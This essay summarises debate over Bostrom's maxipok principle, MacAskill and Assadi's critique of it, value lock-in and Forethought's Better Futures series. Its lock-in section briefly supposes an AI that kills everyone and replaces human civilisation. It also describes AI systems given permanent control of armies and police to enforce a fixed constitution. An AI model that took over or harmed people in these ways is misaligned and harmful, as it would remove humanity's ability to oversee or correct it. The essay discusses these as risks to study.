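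Most possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but this is only weak evidence that the likely ones are worthless too. For example, almost every way of arranging metal fails to make a car, yet car factories reliably make cars.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too. When MacAskill and Assadi polled people informally, most said they wouldn't take a gamble with even odds of death or an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences.

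These reports come from a species that did not evolve to be happy, so they are weak evidence about the best experiences other minds might have. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about the claim, but they argue that Dichotomy would probably be false even if the claim were true.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

Different groups may control different parts of space. If those who make valorium hold 30 per cent of the resources, the future will be worth about 30 per cent of the best possible one, even if everything else is worthless. Raising their share to 31 per cent would add one percentage point. Individuals might also split their wealth between good causes and selfish ones. The value of the future could then fall anywhere between the two clusters, and small changes in who settles space would improve it without preventing any catastrophe.

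A commenter replied that with enough groups, the differences would average out. If there were 10,000 equal territories, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of using its resources well, the share of all resources used well would almost certainly be between 29 and 31 per cent. Nearly all futures with space settlement would then be about equally good, and surviving until settlement would matter most. But the commenter treats the 30 per cent as fixed. If better institutions on Earth raised every territory's chance to 33 per cent, the future would be a tenth better.

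MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is based on uncertainty. We don't know whether societies converge, whether value has a limit or whether valorium exists. Someone who thinks futures might form two clusters, but might instead spread out evenly, gives some probability overall to many futures in between.

The paper admits that this is too quick. If the best futures would be far better in a world where Dichotomy is true, that possibility could dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely. But the same reasoning leads to fanaticism. Suppose someone gives a 90 per cent chance to the view that the best uses of resources are ten times as good as ordinary ones, and a 10 per cent chance to the view that they are 1,000 times as good. The second view contributes 100 to the expected value, and the first only 9. A 1 per cent chance that they are 100,000 times as good would then contribute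 1,000, and so on without end.

Uncertainty about Dichotomy doesn't automatically favour trajectory changes, though. In the earlier example, making surviving futures 2 per cent better had an impact of 0.016, against 0.01 for reducing the risk. If there is a 50 per cent chance that Dichotomy is true, in which case the improvement would achieve nothing, its expected impact drops to 0.008, less than the impact of reducing the risk. So the argument works against anyone who is certain of Dichotomy, but someone who merely finds it likely may still have good reason to follow maxipok.

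### Lock-in this century

Maxipok could also be right if only existential catastrophes have permanent effects. Laws, empires and religions come and go, and the result of a twenty-first-century election may make no difference in a million years. People who make this "wash-out" objection usually treat extinction as the one exception.

MacAskill and Assadi point out that the objection supports only efforts to keep some civilisation going. An artificial intelligence that killed everyone might build a civilisation of its own. To say that that civilisation would be worse than a human one, we have to predict the quality of the distant future, which is impossible according to the objection.

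Even human extinction may not permanently end civilisation in our part of the universe. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill guesses that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50 per cent. If these replacements were as good as we would have been, preventing human extinction would be worth about 75 per cent less than if nothing would replace us.

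The case for other permanent effects rests on lock-in, an event after which certain values, institutions or distributions of power become effectively permanent. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make extreme lock-in possible. Institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

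MacAskill explains how a dominant world power might do this. It would train an AI system to understand a constitution and have the goal of enforcing it, then put that system in charge of the army and police. It would store copies in many places, so that no accident could destroy them all. Whenever later versions seemed to be drifting from their original purpose, it could reload the original and check them against it, as if Americans could bring back James Madison to ask what he had meant.

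Other technologies could have similar effects. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the army and the Politburo with copies of himself. A regime could also design new minds to approve of it, and would then hardly need to spy on them. Believers might alter their own brains so that no evidence could shake their faith.

In space, distance could preserve the first division of territory, because attackers would have to travel for years towards a defender who could put clouds of dust in their path or threaten to destroy whatever they had come to take. Before any of this is possible, a dictator who expects to hold power for ten years might use that time to secure another 20, and by then have the AI needed to stay in power for ever.

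MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. This is a modest claim if the forecasters who put extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent are right. But it is still a judgement, and a participant in an online debate in 2025 had the opposite hunch. Rulers could use the mechanisms for lock-in, but they might not want to, or might not get it right the first time. One commenter noted that even an AI with fixed goals would keep learning, and that new evidence could change what it thought those goals required.

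Robin Hanson complains in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill conflated two processes in his earlier work. An immortal power might take over the world and forbid any change, or values might stop changing because competition among many groups in a stable universe has made the fittest values common. What we do now could matter more in the first case, since the outcome could depend heavily on who takes over first. If competition selects the same values wherever it starts, changing the starting point achieves little.

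### Can a rule of thumb be false?

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic of the paper objected to the idea that maxipok could be false, because Bostrom called it a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb can be more or less useful than its rivals, but a case where it gives the wrong answer doesn't refute it, just as an occasional emergency doesn't refute "look before you leap". The critic wasn't sure he would have accepted the precise version of maxipok even when he broadly believed in the principle, and he doubted that Bostrom would have accepted it in 2013.

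This is a fair reading of Bostrom, whose email to Beckstead already allowed that values and coordination can vary by degree. But MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge that they are making the principle precise, and Bostrom also wrote that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration. A rule that dominates other considerations has to be right in most of the important cases.

The same critic wanted practical guidance for finding something better. MacAskill and Assadi propose that people work on "grand challenges", which they define as events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their examples include the legal rights of digital beings and the rules for dividing up space. They also suggest requiring governments to renew major treaties periodically, so that early mistakes don't become permanent. These are sensible topics to study, but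 the paper doesn't estimate how much good any particular project would do.

A reader of Forethought's summary, *Against Maxipok*, complained that we don't even know how to reduce existential risk, since either slowing AI down or racing to build it safely might be the answer. If that's right, choosing the best rules for settling other galaxies is presumably even harder.

The critic's most substantial suggestion was a weaker form of Dichotomy. He thought most lock-ins that predictably damage the future would leave it less than 10 per cent as good as it would otherwise have been. They would then be existential catastrophes, so preventing them would already fall under maxipok. He accepted some exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. The main disagreement is over whether such exceptions are rare, and nobody has much evidence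 about that.

Another commenter defended maxipok as something people can agree on. The United States, China and Russia might promise not to do anything that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values should last for ever. A participant in the 2025 debate described trajectory changes, with some exaggeration, as long-term power grabs by people with a certain set of values. The unilateralist's curse adds to this worry, because if many groups could each lock in the values they think best, the most overconfident group might act first.

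### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill had made a broader case for looking beyond survival in Better Futures, a series of essays that Forethought published in August 2025. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025), which he wrote with Philip Trammell, treats the expected value of the future as *S* × *F*. *S*, for surviving, is the probability that we avoid an existential catastrophe this century. *F*, for flourishing, is how good the future will be if we survive, as a fraction of the best we could feasibly achieve.

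In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill uses illustrative figures of 80 per cent for *S* and 10 per cent for *F*, which are close to his own views. Raising *S* to 100 per cent would add 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Raising *F* to 100 per cent would add 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. Even raising *F* from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing the risk of catastrophe. The table gives the ratio for other values, including much more pessimistic estimates of survival in the last two rows.

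| Chance of surviving (*S*) | Value if humanity survives (*F*) | Gain from perfect flourishing, as a multiple of the gain from certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 10% | 2.3 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5 |

In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, his summary of the series, MacAskill (2025) said that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. Judging by the table, he conceded too much. The argument depends on whether *S* is greater than *F*, and even someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 80 per cent can find more at stake in flourishing.

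A commenter objected that getting through this century isn't enough, because humanity also has to survive the centuries after it. MacAskill replied that later dangers reduce the value of surviving and of flourishing in the same proportion, so they don't change how the two compare.

Trammell and MacAskill add that the worlds we save may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. If we prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that we live in the badly run world. The future we have saved then has an expected value of only 1.9 per cent, instead of the 10 per cent we would have assumed by averaging the two worlds.

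One reader doubted that danger and bad government are so closely linked. The reader argued that competition between companies and countries makes AI riskier but has also produced much of human progress, so a world that needs saving might be unusually promising. MacAskill replied that competition may not keep producing these benefits after artificial general intelligence, but he admitted he felt torn.

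All these figures describe how much is at stake but don't measure how much anyone can change. MacAskill calls this the weakest part of the case. A company can work on making its AI safe, and a foundation can stockpile protective equipment against pandemics, without anyone else's permission. But giving rights to digital minds or restricting claims to other star systems would require laws and probably treaties. Some of these problems may also arise so late that advanced AI will do most of the work on them.

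MacAskill and Trammell argue that flourishing is perhaps 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, because most people badly want to avoid dying in a catastrophe but few worry about moral mistakes in the distant future. MacAskill concludes only that flourishing deserves roughly the same priority as survival. The forum post *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* goes further, claiming that extra effort would now do more good if spent on flourishing than on reducing existential risk.

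The comparison also depends on what counts as surviving. Trammell and MacAskill count a future as a failure to survive only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A future worth 5 per cent of the best feasible one counts as survival with little flourishing. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, the same future would be a flawed realisation, and so an existential catastrophe. For this reason, a commenter in the 2025 debate's *Discussion Thread* called it a misunderstanding to contrast better futures with reducing existential risk.

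If we follow Bostrom's wording, much of the Better Futures programme falls under maxipok. But his supporters would then have to accept that most existential risk may come from comfortable, peaceful futures that achieve little of what they could. Someone who followed maxipok might move money from pandemic prevention to work on the rules for settling space. Under either definition, maxipok would still not cover small permanent losses, such as the 5 per cent in the world-government example.

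### Aiming at a narrow target

If most value lies in near-best futures, we need some idea of how to reach them. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that, on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of outcomes comes close to the best, so a society that reaches one will probably have aimed for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds that people can still be likely to hit a narrow target, just as engineers routinely build aircraft even though very few arrangements of metal can fly.

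Groups with different values might also trade. People who care only about their own region of space could let others use the rest. The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that such trade matters only if some people, but not all, have the right values and significant power, which it considers a very specific set of conditions. But people in most societies today disagree about morality and share power, so these conditions don't seem far-fetched, though a global dictatorship would remove them.

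The discussion resumed in April 2026, when the Effective Altruism Forum devoted a week to the series. Tremlett (2026) announced the week in *Better Futures Highlight Week*. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one reader questioned the essays' picture of humanity sailing towards a small island, which the essays suggest we will probably miss. The reader would rather improve the ship, so that society reliably moves into better waters even if it never finds the best.

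Moorhouse, answering questions in the same thread, warned against thinking of a future as empty because it achieves only a tiny fraction of what is possible. All its joy and freedom would be real, he said, and it might still be far better than anything in history. He also said that he seldom relies on long-term arguments to decide what to work on at Forethought, because the same questions about AI could matter enormously within our own lifetimes.

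For now, MacAskill's practical proposals are mostly about keeping humanity's options open. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying the large-scale settlement of space and restricting early claims to its resources. MacAskill calls his broader goal "viatopia", a condition in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions after careful reflection. In his email to Beckstead 12 years earlier, Bostrom had proposed something very similar, a civilisation that could be trusted to settle moral questions where possible and to find fair compromises where not.
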